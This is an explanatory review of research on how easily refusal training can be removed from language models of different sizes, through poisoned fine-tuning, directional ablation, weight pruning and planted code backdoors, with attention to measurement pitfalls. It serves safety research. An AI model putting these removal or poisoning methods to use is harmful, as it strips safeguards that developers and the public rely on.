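# How the separability of refusal from capability changes with language model scale

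## What separability and scale mean, and how they are measured

Large language models are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next. Most developers also train the models they release to refuse certain requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. This refusal is distinct from what the model is able to do, and anyone who can retrain or edit the model can try to remove it. The separability of refusal from capability is the degree to which refusal can be removed while the model's abilities stay intact. How separability changes with size matters to anyone who publishes a model's parameters or sells access to retraining, because larger models usually have more dangerous abilities.

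### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are adjusted until it predicts the next token well. Nearly all of its knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on example conversations so that it answers. Safety training, which often takes place within the same stages, adds examples of harmful requests paired with refusals for the model to imitate.

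*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full training sequence for an open model family. Three rounds of pretraining come first, then supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates written answers), preference tuning (it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning (it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones). Safety data can be a small part of this. The Olmo 3 mix, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

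Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through these stages. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test set. The rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the finished assistant, so almost all of the change came in the first stage after pretraining. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, since off-topic answers also count as safe.

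OpenAI uses a similar procedure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes supervised training on examples from a model that was shown the written safety policy, followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded earlier models for refusing or complying correctly. For GPT-5, it switched to a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, which favours partial answers that give general information without the operational detail. A model trained this way often does something between refusing and complying, which makes refusals harder to count.

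A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed this with a harmless skill, solving grade-school word problems. They trained Llama 3.1 models, which can solve such problems, to treat mathematics as forbidden. The 8-billion-parameter model then refused 95.1% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model refused 95.5%. The best methods of bypassing the refusals restored nearly all of the original accuracy, which shows that the models still had the skill.

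A model may also fail to answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for these open-weight models and separately trained them to refuse at a later stage. Removing the refusals from such a model does not restore the missing material.

### Fine-tuning, poisoning and direct edits

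Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It can teach a model legal vocabulary, a house style, or to answer requests it used to refuse. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and A that are 8 wide have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. If W is twice as large on each side and B and A are still 8 wide, the share drops to 0.2%, so the same LoRA setup is not quite the same intervention on a small model and a large one.

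*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) uses "data poisoning" to mean introducing harmful or corrupted examples into training data. Someone may do this deliberately, by hiding harmful examples in an innocent-looking dataset or planting text where developers will collect it, or a careless curator may do it by accident.

Direct edits to a model don't require harmful answers as training data. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A refusal direction runs between the average point for harmful requests and the average point for harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that erasing this direction, an operation known as directional ablation, suppresses refusal in many chat models.

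### Three measures of separability

Removal effort is the amount of data, number of training steps or size of edit needed to bring refusal down to a given level. Residual refusal is the share of harmful test requests that the model still refuses after a given attempt to remove refusal. Both can be read from a curve of refusal against effort, since a researcher can either set a target level of refusal and record the effort needed to reach it, or set the effort and record the refusal that remains.

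*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) gave every model the same search budget and counted refusal as harder to remove when the edited model still refused more of 972 harmful prompts. Young calls this a budget-bound measure, which leaves open what an attacker with more time could do. A model that refused more before the edit may also refuse more afterward for that reason alone, so Young also reports the share of originally refused prompts that the edited model still refuses. Even models from the same family can differ widely before any edit. Latif and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and found unsafe answers to 47.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 31.7% at 1.7 billion, 16.4% at 4 billion and 18.3% at 8 billion.

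Capability cost is the fall in performance that the removal causes, as a share of what the model scored before:

capability cost = 1 − (score after removal ÷ score before removal)

Nikolić and colleagues use the same ratio for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past refusals, and take the model before refusal training as the baseline. They count only the questions the model answers, so that remaining refusals are not mistaken for lost skill. Researchers usually measure general abilities with public benchmarks. Young runs five, two on programming and the others on knowledge and reasoning, school mathematics, and instruction following.

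The measures can give different results. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two models from the same family until each refuses only 5% of harmful test requests.

| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples needed | 100 | 40 |
| Residual refusal | 5% | 5% |
| Benchmark score before | 50 | 80 |
| Benchmark score after | 47 | 72 |
| Capability cost | 1 − 47/50 = 6% | 1 − 72/80 = 10% |

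The large model is more separable when measured by effort, because removing its refusals takes fewer than half as many examples, but less separable when measured by lost competence, because it loses a larger share. A claim such as "larger models learn harm faster" is based on the first row of the table, while the last row is the one that bears on whether refusal is more entangled with competence in larger models. Neither row measures which stripped model is more dangerous. The large model still scores 72 after the damage, compared with 47 for the small one.

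The effort row is also ambiguous because larger models tend to learn most things from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues leave open whether their results reflect this general speed or a special fragility of refusal in large models. They suggest testing whether size speeds up harmful learning more than benign learning. If the large model in the example also needed only 40 examples to learn a harmless habit that took the small one 100, its learning harmful behavior from 40 examples would not be evidence of anything specific to refusal.

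The cost row is also sensitive to the scoring baseline and, more importantly, to chance. Guessing alone scores 25 on a four-option multiple-choice test, and if only points above 25 count, the two losses become 12% and about 15%, which are much closer together. With 500 questions and independent runs, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 50 is about 3 points, so the small model's whole loss could be noise. Ranking models by small capability losses therefore requires large benchmarks.

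### Parameters, compute and generation

"Larger" has several meanings in this literature. It usually refers to parameter count, which is what "scale" means from here on unless another sense is named. It can also refer to training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, write training compute as C = M·D, where M is the number of operations the model performs per token and D is the number of training tokens. Training the same network on twice as much text doubles C without adding parameters.

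Generation, meaning order of release, is an even looser measure. One of Young's pairs compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from September 2024 with a 4-billion-parameter one from February 2026. The newer model is also smaller and has a different attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another). If it kept more of its refusals, we couldn't tell from that pair alone whether age, size or architecture was responsible.

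Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. In an ordinary, dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for its V4 Pro, and 285 billion total and 13 billion active for the smaller V4 Flash.

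The difference in scale between two models can depend on whether it is measured in total parameters, active parameters or GPU-hours of training. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller one (116.8 billion versus 20.9 billion) but 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion), and it took almost ten times as many GPU-hours to train. Tian and colleagues warn that neither parameter count is a reliable proxy for performance, and cite a model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters that performs about as well as a dense model of 7 billion. The slope of a trend line through dense and mixture-of-experts models together can depend on which measure is on the horizontal axis.

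Comparisons within a model family are less confounded, because the members share a developer and broadly the same data and safety recipe. Yuan and colleagues studied safety training in two pairs of models. In one pair, they changed only the safety method and held architecture, pretraining data and the rest of the recipe constant. The other pair, the released o3 and GPT-5, also differed in architecture, data and overall ability, which made the comparison more realistic but the effect of the safety method harder to isolate. Comparing one company's small model with another's large one makes the effect of size hard to isolate for the same reasons. Bowen and colleagues address this by giving each model family its own baseline in their regression, so that the estimated effect of size comes from differences between models in the same family.

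Models in the same family can still differ in more than size. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, might explain why Google's Gemma 2 departs from the trend in other families. Latif and colleagues ran their two larger Qwen3 models, but not the two smaller ones, at reduced numerical precision. A trend within a family also typically rests on only two to four sizes.

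### Counting refusals and scoring harm

The simplest way to count refusals is keyword matching. A program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and marks any response that contains one as a refusal. Its errors can be large. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 responses from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases agreed with their labels on 77.5% of the responses and missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly. Keyword matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), agreeing with human labels on 90.0% of responses. The error rate evidently depends on the models and prompts tested, which is a problem for research on scale. If larger models refuse in subtler words, keyword matching will record them as complying, and they will look less safe only because of their phrasing.

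The usual alternative is a judge, a second language model that labels each response. WildGuard, a classifier built for this job, agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, versus 90.0% for string matching in the same comparison. Judges have trouble with partial refusals. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a judge wrongly flagged responses that declined the core request and then gave general information about the topic, until the researchers rewrote its instructions. Young, who scored every response both ways, found that keywords and WildGuard gave similar refusal rates on average but differed by a mean of 7 percentage points on individual models, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar residual refusal.

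A response that contains no refusal may still be useless, so many studies score harmfulness instead. The best-known scale comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge decides whether the response refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it was, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

On a 0-to-1 scale, this score averaged 0.012 higher than human ratings of 1,361 responses, while string matching averaged 0.484 higher. Cruder harm scales make other errors. One judge tested for *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) gave average harmfulness scores of 4.4 out of 5 to irrelevant answers and 4.7 to responses that merely repeated the prompt.

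The StrongREJECT formula combines whether a model refuses with the quality of its answer. That suits an estimate of danger, but it can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. In a hypothetical case, two models refuse every request before fine-tuning and none after it. The small model's answers score 0.4 for quality and the large model's score 0.8. The large model's harmfulness score therefore rises twice as much, although both models lost the same refusals. Bowen and colleagues subtract the score before fine-tuning, which corrects for unequal starting points but doesn't solve this problem, because both models started at zero.

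The remedy is to report the parts separately. In *INSEP* (2026), a study of a defence against directional ablation, a judge answers three yes-or-no questions about each response (did it refuse, is it coherent, does it address the request directly?), and a different model scores harm. AgentHarm, which tests models on harmful multi-step tasks using software tools, scores task completion and flags refusals separately, as *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The flag covers every message in the run because a model may make several tool calls before it declines. Splitting the judgement into parts also seems to make judges more accurate. The two strongest methods in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) both did this. The paper also found that the choice of evaluator could change the conclusion about whether an attack had worked.

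## Theoretical reasons for size to help or hinder separation

No single theory predicts how separability should change with model size. The available arguments come from work on learning speed, geometry and data compression, most of it done for other purposes. Some suggest that separation gets easier with size, and others that it gets harder. Several can be true at once because they concern different measures of separability.

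### Faster learning and smaller adjustments

The simplest reason to expect easier removal is that larger models need fewer examples to learn anything. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that turn tokens into vectors) on up to 23 billion tokens. They recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Larger models reached a given loss in fewer training steps and on less text. One equation fitted the results, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

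L(N, D) = [(N_c ÷ N)^(α_N ÷ α_D) + D_c ÷ D]^α_D

A larger model saves the most data when the target loss is close to the lowest loss the smaller model can reach. With the paper's constants (roughly α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.095, N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ and D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³), a model with 100 million parameters needs about 1.1 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0, and a model with 1 billion parameters needs half as many. At a loss of 4.0, which is easy for both to reach, each needs about 25 million tokens and the larger model saves only 2%.

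If harmful fine-tuning follows the same pattern, removing refusal should take less effort in larger models. This is an analogy, since Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on web text in models trained from scratch. Models of any size may also learn to stop refusing easily, in which case size would make little difference. Faster learning would help developers too, since they would need fewer examples to teach a large model to refuse. The argument does not imply that refusal is more fragile than other learned behavior. The comparison with benign fine-tuning that Bowen and colleagues suggest could test whether it is.

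In the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a later scaling law that revised this advice, favouring slightly smaller models and more data. The revision concerns how to divide a compute budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats sample efficiency as a separate observation, so the finding on sample efficiency still stands.

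A related argument concerns the size of the adjustment. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers a researcher has to train to teach an existing model a new task. They kept the original parameters θ₀ fixed and trained a short list z of d numbers, which a fixed random projection P spread across the whole network:

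θ = θ₀ + P(z)

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Base needed 896 and the larger RoBERTa-Large needed 207. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension also tended to fall as a model's total parameter count rose across a wider set of published models. It fell steadily, too, as they pretrained a single model for longer.

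By this reasoning, a smaller edit should be enough to change refusal in a larger model. A LoRA of fixed rank would then be no weaker in the larger model, even though it makes up a smaller share of the parameters.

The evidence for the size trend has gaps. Training one recipe at many sizes was too expensive, so Aghajanyan and colleagues compared models that also differed in pretraining method. Among models of similar size, the method made a large difference. They also measured intrinsic dimension in two ways, and the simpler one, which ignores the network's division into layers, reversed the order of the two BERT models on the sentence test, giving 1,861 for the smaller and 2,493 for the larger. If erasing a single direction already removes refusal in a small model, as Arditi and colleagues reported for many chat models, extra size may not simplify refusal much further.

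### Room for separate features

Wider networks may also make refusal easier to remove without harming capability. In this literature, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents some property of the text, such as being in French or asking for something dangerous. Two features interfere when their directions overlap. The cosine of the angle between them measures the overlap, from 0 at a right angle to 1 for the same direction.

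If features pointed in random directions in a space of d dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them would be about 1/√d. This is because the squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and for a random vector each has the same average, 1/d. Deleting a direction r of length 1 from a vector v leaves v − (r·v)r. This reduces the squared length of v by (r·v)², which would average 1/d of the total.

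| Width d | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Average squared length lost, 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.049% |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.012% |

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a standard network has about 12 × layers × d² parameters, where d is the width, so quadrupling the width at the same depth multiplies the parameter count by sixteen. Quadrupling the width also halves the typical overlap and cuts the collateral loss to a quarter. On this argument, removing refusal should reduce capability less in larger models.

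The predicted improvement is probably too small to detect. Squared length doesn't convert directly into benchmark points, but losing 0.05% of it in the narrower model is unlikely to produce a detectable change when the standard error is about 3 points. If an edit does cause a measurable loss, it is probably because the features it affects do not point in random directions.

There are good reasons to think they don't. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how networks pack more features into their activations than those activations have dimensions. In a toy network that represented all its features at once, the loss from interference fell in proportion to 1/width across a wide range of feature frequencies, and four families of open models matched the prediction. This result supports the scaling in the table. But training also arranged the features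 by importance, giving the more frequent ones longer vectors and less overlap.

Features with related meanings can overlap. Because the refusal direction is a difference between two averages, it can include other features that distinguish harmful requests, such as talk of weapons or crime. If a useful feature has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, deleting the direction removes 9% of the feature's squared length at any width. Refusal may also occupy more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Deleting five random directions would still remove only 0.24% of the squared length at a width of 2,048, so one overlap with a cosine of 0.3 matters far more than four extra dimensions. Whether overlaps between related features shrink as models widen depends on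 training, so it can't be predicted from the calculation for random vectors.

### Reversion to pretraining

Developers train models on far more ordinary text than safety data, and this imbalance might make refusal easy to lose. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument by treating a language model as a compression program. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so better prediction means a shorter file. A model of limited size can't encode everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring the largest dataset.

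Ji and colleagues consider pretraining data D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂, and a still smaller set D₃ used for later fine-tuning. Under their assumptions about how the data are distributed, they prove that as D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of

k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂|

If a model had 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would deteriorate roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity". They compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

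The theorem predicts that removing refusal takes little effort and causes little loss of capability, since most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which the new examples barely disturb. By itself, it doesn't predict that either the effort or the loss changes with size. Parameter count doesn't appear in k, and the proof assumes only that larger models capture longer sequences from the data. Size could have an indirect effect if developers train larger models on more text.

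Ji and colleagues reported the size effect from an experiment in which they trained Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. In the larger models, the scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared in versions of TinyLlama, a model of fixed size, as its pretraining data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

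Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general law, and Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to quantify whether elasticity grows with parameter count. Elasticity may also not be the cause, since greater sample efficiency alone would make a larger model's score drop faster at first. The TinyLlama result avoids that problem by holding size constant, but Aghajanyan and colleagues found that longer pretraining also lowered intrinsic dimension, which could make any fine-tuning quicker.

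Comparing how quickly models of different sizes acquire and lose refusal could distinguish between the explanations. If elasticity grows with size, larger models should acquire refusal more slowly and lose it faster, whereas if sample efficiency grows with size, they should do both faster. Even full reversion to base-model behavior wouldn't produce full compliance, because base models such as Olmo 3's don't comply with every harmful request.

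Ji and colleagues won a Best Paper award for this work at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and later studies have refined it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that reversion runs in both directions. Models that they had trained into broad misbehaviour returned to normal after a few steps of benign training. Their theory splits the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current outputs. In the simplest case the rebound force is

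−p·Σa² + (1 − p)·Σb²

Here p is the probability that the response will turn out aligned, and a and b are the probabilities of each possible next token in aligned and unaligned responses, respectively. A sum of squared probabilities is largest when a few tokens have most of the probability. So a model that almost always refuses, and always in the same words, is pushed strongly away from refusing. Consistent with this, models in the experiments that were trained on template-like refusals lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones.

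Huang and colleagues also found that after they reversed the safety training, models that had originally received more of it relearned safe behaviour faster, even from the same starting score. A simple pull toward pretraining doesn't explain this. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples and attributes more of the reversion to the examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

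Neither refinement confirms the size effect. Huang and colleagues used three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but the models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. The researchers' theory also allows for the opposite trend, since rebound should weaken with size if larger models vary the wording of their refusals more.

### Refusal that depends on understanding

The most direct argument that refusal is harder to remove from larger models is that refusing well takes competence. Wei, Huang and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) that to decline a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. A larger model may draw on a richer understanding of consequences to do this. If refusal and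 competence rely on the same mechanisms, damaging one should damage the other, and removing refusal should reduce capability more in larger models.

However, refusal may depend on an understanding of harm without that understanding depending on refusal. If so, an edit confined to the last step, from recognising harm to declining, would remove almost no capability at any model size. The loss should grow with size only if training ties refusal and understanding together more tightly in larger models, or if removal methods become worse at isolating that last step.

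In an early attempt, Wei and colleagues partly isolated refusal in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They scored each weight's importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that mattered mainly for refusals, about 3% of the total. An analysis by rank, which breaks each weight matrix into independent components, gave about 2.5%. Removing the isolated weights raised the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before.

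The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 could be larger than it looks, because the benchmarks offer two or four options per question and guessing would average about 0.375. The fall would therefore remove almost 40% of the score above chance. One of the edits by rank did better. In ordinary use, 71% of responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, and accuracy stayed at 0.58. The results were similar at both model sizes, but the sizes are too close together to reveal a trend.

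Wei and colleagues froze the roughly two-thirds of weights most important for safety in a 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary examples. The model still failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when no weights were frozen. Fine-tuning apparently bypassed the original mechanism, so sparse safety weights matter mainly for direct edits rather than fine-tuning.

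A later study, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), questioned whether safety has a separate location in a model. The researchers examined five Llama and Qwen models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. Changes along those directions were unusually effective at increasing both mathematical skill and harmfulness. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of the two and removed those directions from the resulting weight change, mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together.

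The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wei and colleagues also found that the weights most important for refusals serve general ability. When they removed these weights without first excluding the overlap, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Their 3% is what remained after they subtracted the overlap. The open question about capability loss is whether that remainder shrinks as models grow, and two studies with different methods and no model above 13 billion parameters aren't enough to settle it.

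### Refusal spread through the network or reasoned out

Larger models usually have more layers, and many of the largest divide those layers into experts. If several parts of such a network can each trigger a refusal, an edit that misses some of them will leave refusals behind. For example, an edit that disables each part with 90% probability, independently of the others, would disable all of five parts 59% of the time and all of ten only 35% of the time. If larger models have more of these parts, the same kind of edit should leave more refusals in them, and removing refusal completely should take more effort.

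This prediction assumes that each route can produce refusal on its own. If refusal instead depends on a signal passed from layer to layer, disrupting the signal at any layer is enough to remove refusal, and a deeper model has more layers where this can be done. Adding layers or experts also may not add independent routes, because training may concentrate refusal in a few of them. Fine-tuning might be unaffected in either case because it can adjust many parts of the network at once. Measurements of how refusal is spread across the layers of very large models provide direct evidence on these questions.

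Explicit reasoning may also hinder separation. The first few words of a conventional chat model's response tend to determine whether it refuses, and the theory of Huang and colleagues likewise gives early tokens more weight. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps can include weighing the request against a safety policy. If an edit suppresses only the initial tendency to refuse, the model might still decide to refuse while reasoning. Reasoning models would then refuse more often than conventional models after such an edit, and removing refusal by fine-tuning might require changing the reasoning as well as the answers.

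The reasoning may depend on the features that the edit removed, in which case it would add no protection. Reasoning also comes from training rather than parameter count. If newer and larger models are more likely to use it, a comparison across generations could show refusal becoming harder to remove even though size had no effect. Turning reasoning on and off within one model would test its effect better than comparing models of different sizes.

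The table below gives the change that each argument predicts as parameter count rises, with the training recipe held as constant as possible.

| Argument | Removal effort | Residual refusal after a fixed attempt | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Falls, as for any learned habit | Falls | No prediction |
| Intrinsic dimension | Falls, because smaller edits suffice | Falls | No prediction |
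| Near-orthogonal features | No prediction | No prediction | Falls, from a level already near zero |
| Elasticity, if it grows with size | Falls | Falls quickly, then levels off near the base model's rate | Stays low |
| Shared understanding | Rises if the edit has to spare competence | No prediction | Rises |
| Spread over layers and experts | Rises for direct edits | Rises if the routes are alternatives | Rises if the edit has to cover more of the network |
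| Decision during reasoning, if larger models reason more | Rises if the reasoning also has to change | Rises after edits that affect only the initial response | No prediction |

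## Fine-tuning on poisoned data across model sizes

If larger models learn from fewer examples, a few harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset should change a large model more than a small one. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two experiments, which gave opposite results. Both used Tk-Instruct, a family of open models that follow written task instructions, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

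In one experiment, researchers added 100 mislabelled examples to the training data to teach three models that any text mentioning James Bond is positive. They then put the name into negative texts from 13 classification tasks not used in training. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the smallest model labelled about 40% of these texts positive, and the other two labelled nearly all of them positive. The larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given error rate.

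In the other experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The phrase lowered average scores by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 in the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. Larger models may learn new associations more readily and still be harder to make fail across tasks. The gap could also be partly noise, since repeated runs of one setup, with poison in 18 training tasks, lowered average scores by between 8.0 and 43.5 points. The results varied much less with poison in 36 tasks.

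Neither experiment involved refusal, and three model sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend. Bowen and colleagues say they ran a larger study because these results were mixed and lacked statistical analysis.

### Twenty-four models and three datasets

The larger study appeared in the proceedings of AAAI 2025, a major academic conference on AI. Bowen and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, fine-tuned 24 safety-trained open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Gemma and Gemma 2 from Google, Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 1.5 and 2 from Alibaba, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI.

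The researchers built three datasets of 5,000 examples each. Harmful examples made up 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of a dataset (0 to 100 examples).

The harmful-answers dataset mixed book passages with helpful answers to harmful requests. It represents an attempt to remove refusal by hiding a little harmful material among ordinary text, and only this one of the three datasets directly concerns refusal. The political-bias dataset mixed the same kind of book passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, which the language model Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News personality. It represents a case where a company wants balanced training data but curates it badly.

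The third dataset contained a backdoor. Its examples asked for help with a web application and gave the year as 2024 or 2025. The code in the answers was secure for 2024 but had a security hole for 2025. Bowen and colleagues wanted to imitate an attacker who plants such code online in the hope that a developer will collect it.

The researchers trained every model with LoRA for five epochs (complete passes over the data), with its original weights compressed to 4 bits each. They scored each model before training and after every epoch. For harmful answers, they used the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, on 50 harmful requests. They devised similar scores for the other two datasets, running from −1 to 1. They analysed the learned score, which is the change from the same model's score before fine-tuning.

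They also found that commercial models can acquire harmful behaviour through a company's own fine-tuning service despite its moderation, but the sizes of those models are not public, so these results can't be used to estimate the effect of size.

### The size of the effect

Bowen and colleagues estimated the effect of size with a linear regression:

learned score = α_s + γ_p + β × log N

Here N is the parameter count, α_s is a separate baseline for each model family, and γ_p is a separate level for each poisoning rate. The slope β is the expected rise in the learned score when log N goes up by one. A positive slope means larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same training.

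The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, which affects how to read the slope. Its plots of score against size mark the horizontal axis at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion parameters, each about 2.718 times the one before, which suggests natural logarithms. If so, a tenfold increase in size adds ln 10, or about 2.303, to log N. The slope for harmful answers after five epochs was 0.063, so a tenfold increase would raise the predicted score by 0.063 × 2.303 = 0.145. With base-ten logarithms, the predicted score would rise by only 0.063.

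| Dataset | Slope after epoch 1 | Slope after epoch 5 | Standard error, epoch 5 | p-value, epoch 5 | Predicted rise for tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.055 |

The slope for harmful answers predicts a difference of 0.24, about a quarter of the scale, between the study's smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and its largest (72 billion). The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, a tenfold increase in size could plausibly add between about 0.05 and 0.24.

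The effect was statistically significant after every epoch for harmful answers, but only after the fourth and fifth for political bias and never for the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor evidence inconclusive but suggestive. Some later work, such as *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), drops this qualification and cites the study as finding that such behaviour is easier to implant in larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed almost the same number of poisoned examples.

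The p-values may also be somewhat too small. Each model appears in the data once for each poisoning rate, and results from the same model or family tend to be similar. Researchers account for this by grouping related results into clusters when they calculate standard errors. Bowen and colleagues describe the clusters as individual models in the text but as model families in the table captions. If the clusters were families, there were only eight, and a t-test with seven degrees of freedom would be more cautious. It raises the p-value for harmful answers from 0.001 to about 0.016, so the result for refusal remains significant. The p-value for political bias becomes about 0.05, which is borderline.

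Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour "more quickly". If small models were only slower, they should eventually catch up and the slope should shrink. For harmful answers, the slope rose to 0.062 after the second epoch and then stayed between 0.056 and 0.063. But small models had little chance to catch up, because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell steadily to zero. The first epoch accounted for 36% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last for only 4%. The study therefore compares how far models of different sizes get with a fixed amount of training. It doesn't measure how much more training a small model would need to match a large one, which would directly measure removal effort.

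### Fewer harmful examples

Real datasets may contain a much smaller share of harmful material than 0.5%. To test whether the size effect weakens as the share falls, Bowen and colleagues added the product of log N and the log of the poisoning rate to the regression. A positive coefficient on this term means that model size has a weaker effect at lower poisoning rates.

After five epochs, model size made about as much difference to harmful answers with 25 harmful examples as with 100. The coefficient for the interaction between size and poisoning rate was 0.003 (p = 0.889). After one epoch, it was 0.074 (p = 0.001), which puts the slope for model size about 0.10 lower at a poisoning rate of 0.5% than at 2%. The average slope at that stage was only 0.037, so larger models probably had no disadvantage with few harmful examples and little training.

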